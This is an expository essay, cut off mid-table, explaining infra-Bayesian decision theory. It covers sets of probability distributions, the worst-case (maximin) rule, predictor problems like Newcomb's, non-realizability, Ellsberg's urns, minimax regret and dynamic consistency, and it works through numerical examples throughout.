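# Infra-Bayesian decision theory: sets of measures as beliefs, and worlds that depend on the agent's policy

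## Background: deciding in a world that predicts you and that you cannot fully model

Infra-Bayesianism is a mathematical theory of belief and decision for agents that cannot fully describe the world they act in. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel (known online as Diffractor) set it out in a series of essays beginning with *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020). A Bayesian agent expresses its beliefs as a single probability distribution over the ways the world might be, whereas an infra-Bayesian agent uses a set of distributions, or of somewhat more general objects, and rates each course of action by the worst result the set allows.

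Kosoy and Appel were addressing two problems. The first, from philosophy, is how to choose when someone has already predicted the choice and acted on that prediction. The second, from learning theory, is how to learn when the world is too complex to be among the learner's own hypotheses. Both are easiest to state in terms of reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward by trial and error.

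### Policies, environments and expected reward

An agent alternates between taking actions and receiving observations. A history is a sequence of these alternating actions and observations. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action after every possible history. An environment is a rule that gives the probability μ(o | h, a) of observation o after history h and action a. Together, a policy and an environment determine the probability of every history, which is the product of the probabilities of its successive actions and observations.

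Brittany Gelb's *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* (2025) illustrates these definitions with a bird that steps on levers to get seeds. Two levers and two tries are enough here. Lever 1 releases seeds with probability 0.9 and Lever 2 with probability 0.5. Each portion of seeds gives a reward of ½, so the total reward is between 0 and 1. Suppose the bird's policy is to start on Lever 2, then stay there if seeds come and move to Lever 1 if they do not. Four histories are possible under this policy.

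| First try | Second try | Probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lever 2, seeds | Lever 2, seeds | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 1 |
| Lever 2, seeds | Lever 2, nothing | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | ½ |
| Lever 2, nothing | Lever 1, seeds | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | ½ |
| Lever 2, nothing | Lever 1, nothing | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 | 0 |

The expected reward is the average of the rewards weighted by their probabilities, which is 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.225 + 0 = 0.6. A bird that uses Lever 1 both times has an expected reward of 0.9, the highest of any policy in this environment. Many authors, including Gelb, use losses instead of rewards. With rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, loss is 1 minus reward, so the first policy has an expected loss of 0.4 and the second 0.1. Maximising expected reward is therefore equivalent to minimising expected loss.

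A policy specifies what to do after every possible history, including those that never arise when the policy is followed. The rule above must therefore specify what the bird would do after an empty try on Lever 1, even though a bird that follows the rule never starts on Lever 1. The example has 32 policies that involve no randomness, because there are two choices of first lever and two choices after each of the four possible first histories. In an ordinary environment, the choices for histories that never arise don't affect the reward, but they can matter a great deal once someone else knows the policy.

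### Newcomb's problem

The standard example of a predicted choice is Newcomb's problem, named after the physicist William Newcomb and made known by the philosopher Robert Nozick in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) states it as follows. An agent stands before a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. Before leaving, a predictor whose past predictions were right 99% of the time put the million in the opaque box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty.

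Causal decision theorists rate an act by what it would cause. The agent's choice cannot change what is in the opaque box, so taking both boxes yields exactly $1,000 more than taking one, whatever the probability that the opaque box is full. Agents who reason this way take both boxes, and they usually leave with $1,000 because the predictor foresees their choice and leaves the opaque box empty.

Evidential decision theorists rate an act by how good it would be to learn that they had performed it. They take one box because the expected payout is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 given that the agent takes one box, and 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000 given that it takes both.

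In updateless decision theory, which goes back to Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), the agent chooses a whole policy instead of a single act. It picks the policy with the highest expected reward, calculated before it observes anything, and then follows that policy even if another act later seems to offer more reward. In Newcomb's problem it takes one box, because the predictor fills that box for agents with this policy.

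Yudkowsky and Soares propose functional decision theory, which treats the agent's way of deciding as a fixed mathematical function. The agent should choose the output of that function that would have the best results. Because the predictor has an accurate model of the function, her prediction matches the agent's act, much as two working calculators agree on a sum, so the better output is to take one box.

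The last two theories are closely related, and both differ from the evidential view even though all three give the same verdict here. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate how their theory differs from it by imagining a lesion that causes both a love of smoking and, separately, cancer. Smoking is harmless in this case, but it is evidence of having the lesion, so an evidential reasoner abstains. A functional reasoner smokes, because the lesion, unlike the predictor, contains no model of anyone's decision. Defenders of taking both boxes answer that Newcomb's problem rewards people for being irrational. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the predictor responds only to which act the agent will choose, not to the reasoning behind it, and that any agent is free to be the kind that takes one box. That dispute about rationality remains open. The narrower mathematical question is how to describe such a world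 formally, so that one can calculate the best policy in it.

### When the environment depends on the policy

An ordinary environment cannot, in general, describe a world that predicts the agent. Suppose a keeper has studied the bird and sets up Lever 2 overnight. The keeper sets the chance of seeds on the first try to 0.9 for birds that would stay on Lever 2 after an empty try, and to 0.1 for birds that would leave. If two birds, one of each kind, both start on Lever 2, they have the same empty history and the same latest action at the first observation, but one has a 0.9 chance of seeds and the other has a 0.1 chance. The function μ(o | h, a) can return only one probability of seeds for that history and action. A policy-dependent environment also takes the agent's whole policy π as an argument, so it has the form μ(o | h, a, π).

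In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) built this extra argument into the standard model of reinforcement learning. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the opaque box may hold a prize of 10, and taking both boxes adds a sure gain of 5. The predictor knows the probability p with which the agent takes one box, and fills the opaque box with that same probability. Taking one box then yields 10p on average, and taking both yields 10p + 5. The expected reward of the policy is p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5), which simplifies to 5 + 5p. This is highest at p = 1, so the best policy is always to take one box, even though taking both boxes is better by 5 under any fixed policy.

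Bell and colleagues note, however, that an ordinary environment can reproduce the payoffs of Newcomb's problem if the predictor guesses the act itself with a fixed accuracy and the agent cannot randomise in a way hidden from the predictor. In one such environment, the opaque box is full with probability 0.99 after the agent takes one box and with probability 0.01 after it takes both. The simple Newcomb's problem is therefore a weak test of any new formalism. The hard cases are those in which the world responds to the agent's probabilities, or to what the agent would do after a history that never occurs.

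*Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) contains a pure case of the latter. In one of its environments, a simulator runs the agent's policy on an altered history, identical to the real one except that every past reward is 0. The agent receives a reward of 1 if its real action matches the simulated one and −1 otherwise. Its reward therefore depends on what it would do if all its past rewards had been 0.

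This kind of dependence also occurs outside puzzles. Bell and colleagues describe self-driving cars that human drivers cut in front of because the cars are known to be cautious. A trial that randomly set a car to drive carefully or aggressively each day, without other drivers knowing which, would miss this effect because those drivers respond to the car's reputation rather than to how it drives that day.

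### Learning by Bayes's rule, and the assumption behind it

So far the agent has known its environment. An agent that doesn't can start with a set of candidate environments, called hypotheses, and a prior, which assigns a probability to each. After each observation, the agent updates these probabilities by Bayes's rule. It multiplies each hypothesis's probability by the probability that hypothesis gave to the observation, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the bird has two hypotheses with equal prior probability, one that Lever 2 gives a portion of seeds with probability 0.5 and the other that it does so with probability 0.9. After one portion, the second hypothesis has probability 0.45 / (0.25 + 0.45), or about 0.64. After two portions in a row, it has about 0.76.

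With this procedure, the agent's predictions converge to the true probabilities if the true environment is among its hypotheses and has a prior probability above zero. Learning theorists call this assumption realizability, and say that such a prior has a grain of truth. The convergence follows from a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published in 1962. Gelb notes in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (2025) that the guarantee holds only along the path the agent actually takes, so an agent that keeps to one policy may stay wrong forever about what another policy would have led to.

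Without realizability, how well Bayesian learning works depends on luck. Gelb illustrates this with an observer who watches an endless series of coin flips and assumes that the coin has a fixed, unknown bias, with all biases equally likely. Bayes's rule then gives the next flip a probability of heads equal to (heads so far + 1) / (flips so far + 2). If the coin does have a fixed bias, the forecast converges to it. If the flips instead alternate strictly between heads and tails, no hypothesis is true, but the forecast settles at ½, the best available approximation. If the runs double in length (one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails, and so on), the forecast keeps going wrong however many flips the observer sees. After the four heads, the forecast for heads is 6/9, and eight tails follow. The forecast then falls to 6/17, and sixteen heads follow. At the end of every run, the observer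 gives a probability near two thirds to the side that is about to stop coming up, and the error takes longer to wear off each time.

The real world is unlikely to be among any agent's hypotheses, partly because of its size and partly because it contains the agent. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) models the environment as a computation whose changes of state run the agent step by step. The world can also contain other agents at least as complex as the first. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy gave two reasons why an agent cannot have a perfect model of itself. First, a paradox arises because an agent that learned a prediction of its own act could do the opposite. Second, the agent has to calculate with all its hypotheses, so each must take less computation than the agent does, which makes the agent too big to fit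 into its own hypothesis class. Gelb calls this limit irreflexivity. Kosoy concluded that Bayesian agents hold a "dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity", since every hypothesis to which they give any probability has that property.

A reader of Gelb's essay objected that learning which hypothesis is true need not require computing it. Suppose an unknown function takes a network of points and returns either the size of the largest group in which all points are linked or the size of the largest group in which none are. Both numbers are infeasible to compute for large networks in general. A learner can still identify the function with one query by submitting a network of n points in which every pair is linked. The first function returns n and the second returns 1. The reply posted to this objection was that the example is correct but does not generalise, because nobody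 could in practice specify a class of hypotheses that is feasible to learn and also contains an exact description of the universe. That seems right for agents in the open world, though it is a judgement of plausibility, not a theorem.

Another response is to keep Bayes's rule and enlarge the hypothesis class. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies agents whose hypotheses describe entire universes that include the agent, so that the agent predicts its own actions along with its observations. To secure a grain of truth, the paper uses reflective oracles, hypothetical devices that answer questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle. The oracle answers at random where a definite answer would contradict itself. Agents with such an oracle can model one another consistently, which removes the paradox of the contrary agent.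 However, no computer can implement the oracle exactly, and an agent that has to compute its own forecasts still faces Kosoy's second argument. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, accordingly regard realizability as implausible for any agent in open-ended use.

### A bet that a Bayesian cannot refuse

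Gelb's thought experiment "Dutch-Booking Bayesians" shows how this failure can lose an agent money. A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent finds acceptable individually but that together leave it worse off. There are two yes-or-no questions, P and Q, and each of the four combinations of true answers has probability ¼. An agent named Omega chooses one of the questions to ask Bob, a Bayesian. Bob can bet on yes, bet on no, or decline to bet. A correct bet wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1. Omega knows the true answers and can predict how Bob would bet on either question.

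Bob assumes that his bet doesn't affect the true answer. Whichever question he hears, his beliefs give one of the two answers a probability of at least ½, so a bet on that answer looks worth at least 0.5 × $1.10 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.05, and he bets. Suppose his beliefs lead him to bet yes on both questions. Omega finds a question that Bob will get wrong and asks it.

| True answer to P | True answer to Q | Omega asks | Bob's result |
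|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | either | +$1.10 |
| yes | no | Q | −$1.00 |
| no | yes | P | −$1.00 |
| no | no | either | −$1.00 |

Bob wins only if he would have been right on both questions, which has probability ¼. His true expected result is ¼ × $1.10 − ¾ × $1 = −$0.475 a round, and by symmetry any other pair of answers gives the same result.

Bob has one chance in four of winning a single round, so Gelb overstates the loss by calling it guaranteed. Over a hundred independent rounds, though, Bob's chance of finishing ahead is below one in 100,000. Catonini and Lanzani (2022), in *A Dutch-book trap for misspecification*, prove that this distinction between certain and average loss holds generally in a related setting. An agent who applies Bayes's rule with wrong probabilities for the evidence is safe from bets that lose money in every case, but not from bets that lose money on average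 whatever the truth is.

Bob cannot learn to avoid these losses while he keeps his assumption. If he notices that his yes-bets mostly fail and switches to no, Omega predicts the switch and chooses questions accordingly. He would decline to bet only if he thought each answer less than 48% likely to be right, which is impossible because the two probabilities sum to 1. He could avoid the losses by believing that the answer is probably no after he bets yes and probably yes after he bets no. An ordinary environment can express this belief, and it fits the data perfectly, but it falsely implies that Bob's bets change the facts. Gelb argues that Bob must accept either this strange causal story or the losses.

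Bob could also do better by betting on the toss of a coin, but only if Omega could not predict the coin, and the rules of the game leave this option aside. He would be right half the time on any question and would earn $0.05 a round on average. However, his own theory gives him no reason to randomize, because under a fixed probability distribution a random mixture of bets is never better than the best bet in the mixture.

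Gelb's other character, Ingrid, is an infra-Bayesian. She holds a set of distributions that covers the ways Omega might pick the question, and for any pair of bets, the set includes a distribution under which she expects to lose. Declining is worth $0 under every distribution, so she declines.

Omega presents both of this section's difficulties at once. The question Bob hears depends on his policy, including how he would have answered the question Omega didn't ask, and none of Bob's hypotheses includes Omega. Gelb explains that the two are connected because, if Omega has a perfect model of Bob, a perfect model of Omega would include a perfect model of Bob, which Bob cannot have. Kosoy said on AXRP that she therefore regards prediction by others as a special case of non-realizability. The argument depends on how good the predictor is. A predictor that relies only on the agent's past record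 may be simple enough to be one of the agent's hypotheses, but a perfect predictor contains a working copy of the agent's own reasoning, which the agent cannot model from the outside.

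## Sets of probability distributions and the worst-case rule

Ingrid turned down Omega's bets because she judged each one by the distribution in her set under which it did worst. Such a set expresses what economists call Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished risks with known odds from uncertainty that nobody can measure. An agent has Knightian uncertainty about a question when it assigns no probabilities to the possible answers, which is different from assigning them with little confidence. A Bayesian who knows nothing about a coin and assigns ½ to heads will take the same bets on the next toss as one who has seen it land heads in half of ten thousand tosses.

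*Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (Halpern and Leung, 2013) shows how much a decision can depend on an arbitrary probability. A robot carrying 1,000 cupcakes to a banquet falls down a flight of stairs. If the stairs are ten feet high, one cupcake has broken, and if they are fifteen feet high, ten have. The robot's map is consistent with both heights. The client will accept one broken cupcake but not ten. The robot can continue to the banquet, go back for new cupcakes, or open the box and count, which reduces utility by 4,999 units.

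| Act | One cake broken | Ten cakes broken |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 10,000 | −10,000 |
| Go back | 0 | 0 |
| Check | 5,001 | −4,999 |

Let p be the probability that only one cake has broken. Carrying on then has an expected payoff of 20,000p − 10,000, checking has 10,000p − 4,999, and going back has 0. Checking is best only when p is between 0.4999 and 0.5001. A robot that sets p to 0.5 because it has no idea will therefore check, but it would carry on if it set p to 0.51 and go back if it set p to 0.49.

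### Credal sets and the maximin rule

A credal set is a closed, convex set of probability distributions. Convex means that the set contains every mixture of its members, and closed means that it contains the limit of every converging sequence of them. When there are two outcomes, the probability of one of them determines the distribution, so a credal set is an interval of probabilities. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (2018) uses a coin whose probability of heads lies somewhere from 0.28 to 0.7. An interval containing a single point represents an ordinary Bayesian belief, and the interval from 0 to 1 represents complete ignorance.

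Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, writes the rule for choosing with a credal set K in this form:

a* = argmax_a min_{ν ∈ K} E_{b∼ν}[r(a, b)]

Here r(a, b) is the reward for decision a when the unknown state of the world is b. For each decision, the agent finds the distribution ν in K that gives the lowest expected reward. It then takes the decision for which that lowest value is highest. This is the maximin rule, and it applies to whole policies in the same way, with a set of environments in place of K. If the problem is stated in losses instead of rewards, the agent minimises the highest expected loss.

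Kosoy and Appel describe the minimum as the choice of an opponent called Murphy, who sees the agent's policy and then picks the distribution in the set that is worst for that policy. For Kosoy, Murphy is only a mathematical way to express aversion to the part of the uncertainty that has no probabilities. Murphy picks a distribution, not an outcome, so if the set contains only the distribution for a fair coin, Murphy can't make the coin land tails, and the agent values bets on it as a Bayesian does.

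The robot's Knightian uncertainty covers every p from 0 to 1. Its worst expected payoffs are −10,000 for carrying on, −4,999 for checking and 0 for going back, so under the maximin rule it goes back.

### Ellsberg's urns

In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg described a pattern of choice that no single prior can explain. Urn I holds 50 red and 50 black balls. Urn II holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportion. People say how much they value four bets, each of which pays $100 if they correctly name the color of a ball drawn at random from one urn. Bets A and B are on red and black from urn I, and bets C and D are on red and black from urn II. People usually value A and B equally, and C and D equally, but they value C and D less than A and B.

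For a Bayesian whose utility is linear in money, C is worth 100q dollars, where q is the probability of red from urn II, and D is worth 100(1 − q) dollars. These values sum to $100 for any q, however lopsided the prior for urn II. By the same argument, the values of A and B sum to $100. So this Bayesian can't value A and B each above both C and D, because A and B would then have the higher sum.

The agent can instead hold a credal set for urn II in which q ranges from ½ − t to ½ + t. Murphy picks the lowest q for a bet on red and the highest for a bet on black, so C and D are both worth 100(½ − t). With t = 0.1, each is worth $40, while A and B are still worth $50. This reproduces the pattern and treats red and black symmetrically. Ellsberg's urns are evidence of how people choose, though, and a Bayesian can answer that people choose badly.

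The two bets on urn II also show how an agent with a credal set values a hedge. Holding both C and D guarantees $100, so the pair is worth $100, although each bet alone is worth $40. An agent that may take only one bet can toss a fair coin to choose between them. It then wins with probability ½ for every q, which raises its worst expected payout from $40 to $50, provided that the proportion of balls doesn't depend on how the coin lands. Bob, with his single prior, had no such reason to randomise.

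This behaviour violates independence, a standard axiom of Bayesian decision theory. The axiom requires that an agent who prefers one option to another keeps that preference when each is mixed in the same proportion with a third option. With t = 0.1, the agent prefers a sure $45 to bet C. If each is instead combined with bet D, with a half chance of getting either part, the preference reverses, because the mixture of C and D is worth $50 and the mixture of $45 and D is worth only 22.50 + 20 = $42.50. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proved in 1989 that an agent chooses as if by the maximin rule over a set of distributions exactly when it satisfies two conditions in place of independence, along with some more routine axioms. As Halpern and Leung summarise the theorem, the first condition is that independence holds for mixtures with a sure payment, and the second is that an agent indifferent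 between two options never ranks a mixture of them lower.

The theorem also gives exactly one closed convex set for each such pattern of preferences, so the theory needs no other sets. Suppose we learn that urn II holds either exactly 40 or exactly 60 red balls. The set {0.4, 0.6} is not convex, but adding all the numbers between 0.4 and 0.6 changes no decision. A bet's expected payout under a mixture is an average of its expected payouts under the members of the mixture, so it can't fall below the lowest of them. Closing a set doesn't change any decision either. If the proportion of red is above 0.4 but can be arbitrarily close to it, the expected payout of bet C can get arbitrarily close to $40 without reaching it. Adding 0.4 to the set only turns that limit into a minimum.

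### What was old and what was new

Sets of probabilities are much older than infra-Bayesianism. Kyburg (2013), in *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians*, traces the approach to Isaac Levi's book *The Enterprise of Knowledge* (1980). Peter Walley's 1991 treatise *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* developed a general theory of the lowest expected values over such sets. *Independence Concepts for Convex Sets of Probabilities* (2013) credits Walley with justifying the sets in terms of betting behaviour. The field as a whole is now called imprecise probability.

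Neither Levi nor Walley is a source for the maximin rule. Levi's rule, which Kyburg calls the leading contender in a field without consensus, permits any act that maximises expected utility under at least one distribution in the set. According to Bradley's thesis on scientific uncertainty, Walley favoured an even more permissive rule. Adding mixtures to the set makes no difference under maximin, but it can change which acts Levi's rule permits. If the robot considers only the two extreme hypotheses, p = 0 and p = 1, Levi's rule permits either going back or carrying on. Once the set includes the mixtures, the rule also permits checking, because checking is best at p = ½. The argument that only closed convex sets matter therefore assumes the maximin rule.

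Kosoy said on AXRP that the main novelty of infra-Bayesianism was to connect imprecise probability with reinforcement learning, in which an agent makes a long series of choices, learns which hypotheses hold, and must do nearly as well as if it had known them from the start. In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), the interviewer Daniel Filan described the contribution as a coherent way to combine imprecise probability with an update rule and sequential decisions. Robust reinforcement learning already had worst-case planning over many steps, where the agent guards against the least favourable model in a set. Aryal and colleagues point out that those models usually describe a world that doesn't depend on the agent's policy. Policy dependence is the other novelty of infra-Bayesianism. Murphy moves after the agent has fixed its policy, so the environment can differ between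 policies, and Kosoy and Appel use this to represent predictors.

### Hypotheses that describe part of the world

A credal set can also represent a law that covers only some features of the world. Consider an endless sequence of bits in which the even-numbered bits are flips of a fair coin and the odd-numbered bits can be anything. The matching credal set contains every distribution under which each even bit is 1 with probability ½, whatever the bits before it were. In some members the odd bits are all 0, in some they copy earlier coin flips, and in some they form a sequence that no computer program could generate. An agent with this belief values bets as follows.

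| A bet that pays $1 if | Worst expected payout |
|---|---|
| bit 4 is 1 | $0.50 |
| bit 3 is 1 | $0 |
| bit 3 equals bit 4 | $0.50 |
| bit 4 equals bit 5 | $0 |

The agent knows nothing about bit 3, but it can still assign a probability of one half to bits 3 and 4 matching, because bit 4 is a fair coin flip made after bit 3 is set. A bet that bits 4 and 5 match is worthless to the agent, because Murphy can see bit 4 and then set bit 5 to differ from it.

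Filan asked on AXRP why a Bayesian could not average over all the distributions in such a set. Kosoy answered that the average is itself a single distribution, which makes definite forecasts of every bit, including the odd-numbered ones. For any forecaster, one can construct a sequence in which each odd bit is 1 exactly when the forecaster gives 1 a probability below ½. Suppose a bookmaker offers Bob's earlier terms on every bit, so that a correct guess wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1. A Bayesian who trusts that forecaster bets on every odd bit and loses $1 each time. An agent that believes only the partial law declines those bets and still earns an average of $0.05 on each even bit.

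The agent holds many hypotheses, because a single partial law would be a poor basis for all its decisions. Other hypotheses might be that the odd bits are all 0, or that each bit is the opposite of the one before. The agent gives these hypotheses prior probabilities, as a Bayesian would. To evaluate a policy, it finds the lowest expected reward across the distributions in each hypothesis, then averages these values, weighted by the prior (a later section gives the formula). The agent assumes the worst only about what each hypothesis leaves open. Kosoy said that if the true distribution lies in one of the sets, the agent can learn this and exploit it.

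The theory assigns probabilities to laws, though not to worlds, and Kosoy has suggested one way to choose them. The method starts with a Bayesian prior over complete descriptions of the world that favours simple ones. This prior is too demanding to compute with, so the method replaces each description with a manageable law that the description satisfies, and gives the law that description's probability. The truth need not match any of the original descriptions, as long as it satisfies some informative law on the new list.

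### Objections to assuming the worst

Readers of Kosoy and Appel's essays have objected that the rule looks absurdly cautious, because a person could have a stroke in the next few seconds and sensible people don't plan around that. Kosoy replied that the agent doesn't plan for the worst conceivable case, because its prior can include a hypothesis that the probability of a stroke is below some limit. An agent that learns this hypothesis will give a stroke no more weight than that limit allows.

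Appel added that hypotheses under which the agent's choice makes no difference do not affect its decision. Suppose an agent gives probability 0.95 to an ordinary game in which one option yields 0.9 and another yields 0.5. It gives the other 0.05 to a hypothesis under which anything may happen, including a meteor strike that leaves it with 0 whatever it does. The options are then worth 0.855 and 0.475. Both values are lower by the same factor, so their order is unchanged. A hypothesis that guaranteed bliss whatever the agent did would not affect the decision either.

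This argument works only if the bad hypothesis is equally bad for every option. One reader imagined a hidden enemy that needs energy to do harm, so that an agent afraid of it would burn all the energy within reach. Suppose normal behaviour yields 1 in an ordinary world and 0 in the enemy's world, while burning energy yields 0.2 in the ordinary world and 0.3 in the enemy's. Normal behaviour then has the higher value if the ordinary world's probability is above 3/11, or about 27%. Appel answered with what was in effect the same calculation. The agent behaves normally if its prior is sensible, but the maximin rule alone does not ensure this.

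Aryal and colleagues tested the effect of handling an important uncertainty with the worst-case rule instead of a prior. Their agents chose repeatedly between two arms that paid 1 with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, without knowing which arm was which. In risky worlds, the better-paying arm also carried a small chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent had Knightian uncertainty about whether its world was safe or risky, while each Bayesian agent assigned the risky world a definite probability. The table shows how far each agent's median expected total fell below that of the best policy for its world. The Bayesian figures are for agents that always took the arm with the higher expected reward.

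| Worlds that were risky | Bayesian agent's prior for a risky world | Bayesian shortfall | Infra-Bayesian shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| 99% | 1% | 609.6 | 9.6 |
| 1% | 1% | 0.4 | 39.6 |

In dangerous worlds, the Knightian agent did as well as a well-informed Bayesian and far better than a badly misinformed one. In safe worlds it fell short by 39.6, the loss from choosing the worse arm 99 times, so it almost never chose the better one. The objection that the agent is too cautious is therefore correct when its set includes more distributions than its ignorance justifies. Where the evidence supports a probability, the designer should put that probability in the prior.

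Another objection is that nothing seems to favour the worst case over the best. Readers suspected that the theory would work just as well if the agent rated each option by the most favourable member of the set. Kosoy has agreed that this is true for representing perfect predictors. But if the true distribution is in the set, a maximin agent's expected reward is at least the value it calculated, while an optimist's calculated value is only an upper bound. With the interval from 0.4 to 0.6 for urn II, a maximin agent pays at most $40 for bet C and cannot lose on average. An optimist would pay up to $60, and at that price it would lose $20 on average if the urn held 40 red balls.

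In 1951, Leonid Hurwicz proposed an intermediate rule for choice when evidence is very sparse, as *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) recounts. Hurwicz's rule scores an option by t times its worst value plus (1 − t) times its best, for some fixed t between 0 and 1. Kosoy has shown that a maximin agent with a different set can imitate this rule. The new set replaces every ν in K with the mixture tν + (1 − t)μ*, where μ* is the member of K under which the option selected by Hurwicz's rule does best. The selected option's worst value over the new set equals its Hurwicz score over K. Every other option's worst value over the new set is no higher than its own Hurwicz score, because μ* need not be its best case, so the selected option also wins under the maximin rule. The new set depends on the agent's utility function, though, so the result doesn't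 show that a Hurwicz agent and a maximin agent can share the same beliefs about the world.

That dependence is relevant to a more philosophical objection, that a set of distributions should reflect facts and not someone's attitude to risk. Suppose another agent chooses the odd bits and seems slightly more inclined to choose 1 than 0. A risk-averse person might place a small bet on 1. An agent with complete Knightian uncertainty about the odd bits never would, and it is unclear what facts could show which of them is right. Appel replied that the agent should hold two hypotheses, one in which the odd bits are biased towards 1 and one in which they are unconstrained. It would then probably bet on 1 occasionally and stop if it kept losing.

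Kosoy replied that a credal set is a factual claim that the true distribution lies inside it, and that the agent has its guarantee only if the claim is true. This seems to meet the complaint for credal sets, because the set expresses a factual belief and the caution comes from taking the minimum over it. The reply is less convincing for the more general sets that infra-Bayesian agents need when they update. Kosoy reads those as claims that can be true to a degree, with a guarantee that varies with the true distribution, and it is harder to see how facts alone would determine the degrees.

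### Minimising regret instead

An agent that wants to be cautious but not pessimistic can compare each act with its alternatives. The regret of an act in a given state is the best payoff available in that state minus the act's own payoff. The minimax regret rule selects the act whose largest regret across states is smallest. When the agent has a set of distributions, it selects the act whose largest expected regret over the set is smallest.

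| Act | Regret if one cake broke | Regret if ten broke | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Go back | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Check | 4,999 | 4,999 | 4,999 |

The robot now checks, which many people would find more sensible than abandoning a delivery that may be fine. But regret depends on the menu of available acts. Halpern and Leung add a reckless act that pays 20,000 if one cake broke and −20,000 if ten did. The largest regret of checking rises to 14,999, while that of carrying on stays at 10,000. The robot therefore switches from checking to carrying on because of an act it doesn't take. Under the maximin rule, a new act never changes the order of the old ones. *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (2015) allows the menu that defines regret to differ from the set of acts the agent is choosing from, so a theorist has to specify both.

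Halpern and Leung had a further reason to go beyond plain sets. With a plain set, each distribution counts either fully or not at all, and evidence may fail to change which ones count. Suppose a passer-by truthfully tells the robot that the first 100 cakes are intact. This is much more likely if one cake broke (probability 0.9) than if ten did (about 0.35). Yet if the robot applies Bayes's rule to each distribution separately, one still assigns probability 1 to a single broken cake and the other still assigns probability 1 to ten, so the robot has learned nothing about which to believe.

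Their remedy is to give each distribution a weight between 0 and 1 and multiply its expected regret by that weight. When the agent receives evidence, it multiplies each weight by the probability that the distribution gave to that evidence, then rescales the weights so that the largest is 1. The weight of the ten-cake hypothesis drops to 0.35/0.9, or about 0.39. The largest weighted regret of carrying on falls to about 3,900, below the 4,999 for checking, so the robot carries on. If the observations keep coming from one stable source, the weights concentrate on the distribution nearest to it, and the agent ends up maximising ordinary expected utility.

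Kosoy describes the infra-Bayesian rule as a weighted version of maximin expected utility, whereas Halpern and Leung's is a weighted version of minimax regret, and has given two reasons for preferring maximin. One is that maximin can already express regret if hypotheses may depend on the utility function. In the robot's case, subtracting 10,000 from every payoff in the column for one broken cake, and nothing from the other column, turns each payoff into the negative of a regret. The maximin rule then selects checking, with a worst value of −4,999.

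Kosoy's other reason is that minimax regret works poorly with learning. Its nearest counterpart in learning theory is the adversarial bandit problem, where an agent repeatedly chooses among the same arms and the rewards may follow any pattern. The agent aims to do about as well as the best single arm would have done against the same sequence of rewards. According to Kosoy, achieving this aim would take an infeasible amount of experience in Markov decision processes, the standard models in which actions have lasting effects on the state of the world. Even for bandits, the aim implicitly assumes that the opponent setting the rewards would have made the same moves if the agent had played differently. An opponent who adapts to the agent or predicts it violates this assumption.

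Kosoy has also cited a theorem that almost any performance guarantee one might want can be expressed in infra-Bayesian form. The theorem considers a series of increasingly strict requirements, each of which sets a minimum expected utility for every possible environment. Under mild assumptions, there is an infra-Bayesian hypothesis whose best policies are exactly those that meet the strictest requirement any policy can meet. The theorem is unpublished, so readers cannot check its proof or its assumptions. Kosoy made a similar claim about an earlier version of the framework and acknowledged that its generality was also a drawback, because a theory that can express nearly every goal places few constraints on what a rational agent should do.

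## Updating on evidence without contradicting earlier plans

Halpern and Leung's robot learned nothing from the passer-by because it applied Bayes's rule to each distribution in its set separately. Another fault of this procedure, which economists call full Bayesian updating, is that an agent can choose the best plan available, make an observation it had planned for, and then no longer prefer to follow the plan.

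An agent is dynamically consistent if, after an observation, it ranks the possible continuations as it ranked them beforehand. An agent with a single prior can stay consistent by updating with Bayes's rule. Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, call dynamic consistency the main justification for that rule, because it is the only way of revising probabilities that keeps an expected-utility maximiser to its plans. Consistency is harder to achieve when a set of distributions represents the agent's beliefs.

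### One coin and two worlds

Kosoy and Appel illustrate the problem with a fair coin. The agent sees how the coin lands, says "heads" or "tails", and receives a reward that depends on which of two worlds it is in, COPY or REVERSE HEADS. The agent has Knightian uncertainty between the two worlds.

| Coin | Agent says | Reward in COPY | Reward in REVERSE HEADS |
|---|---|---|---|
| heads | heads | 1 | 0 |
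| heads | tails | 0 | 1 |
| tails | heads | 0 | 0.5 |
| tails | tails | 1 | 0.5 |

Before the coin lands, the agent can choose among four policies that involve no randomness.

| Policy | Expected reward in COPY | Expected reward in REVERSE HEADS | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always say tails | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Match the coin | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always say heads | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Say the opposite | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

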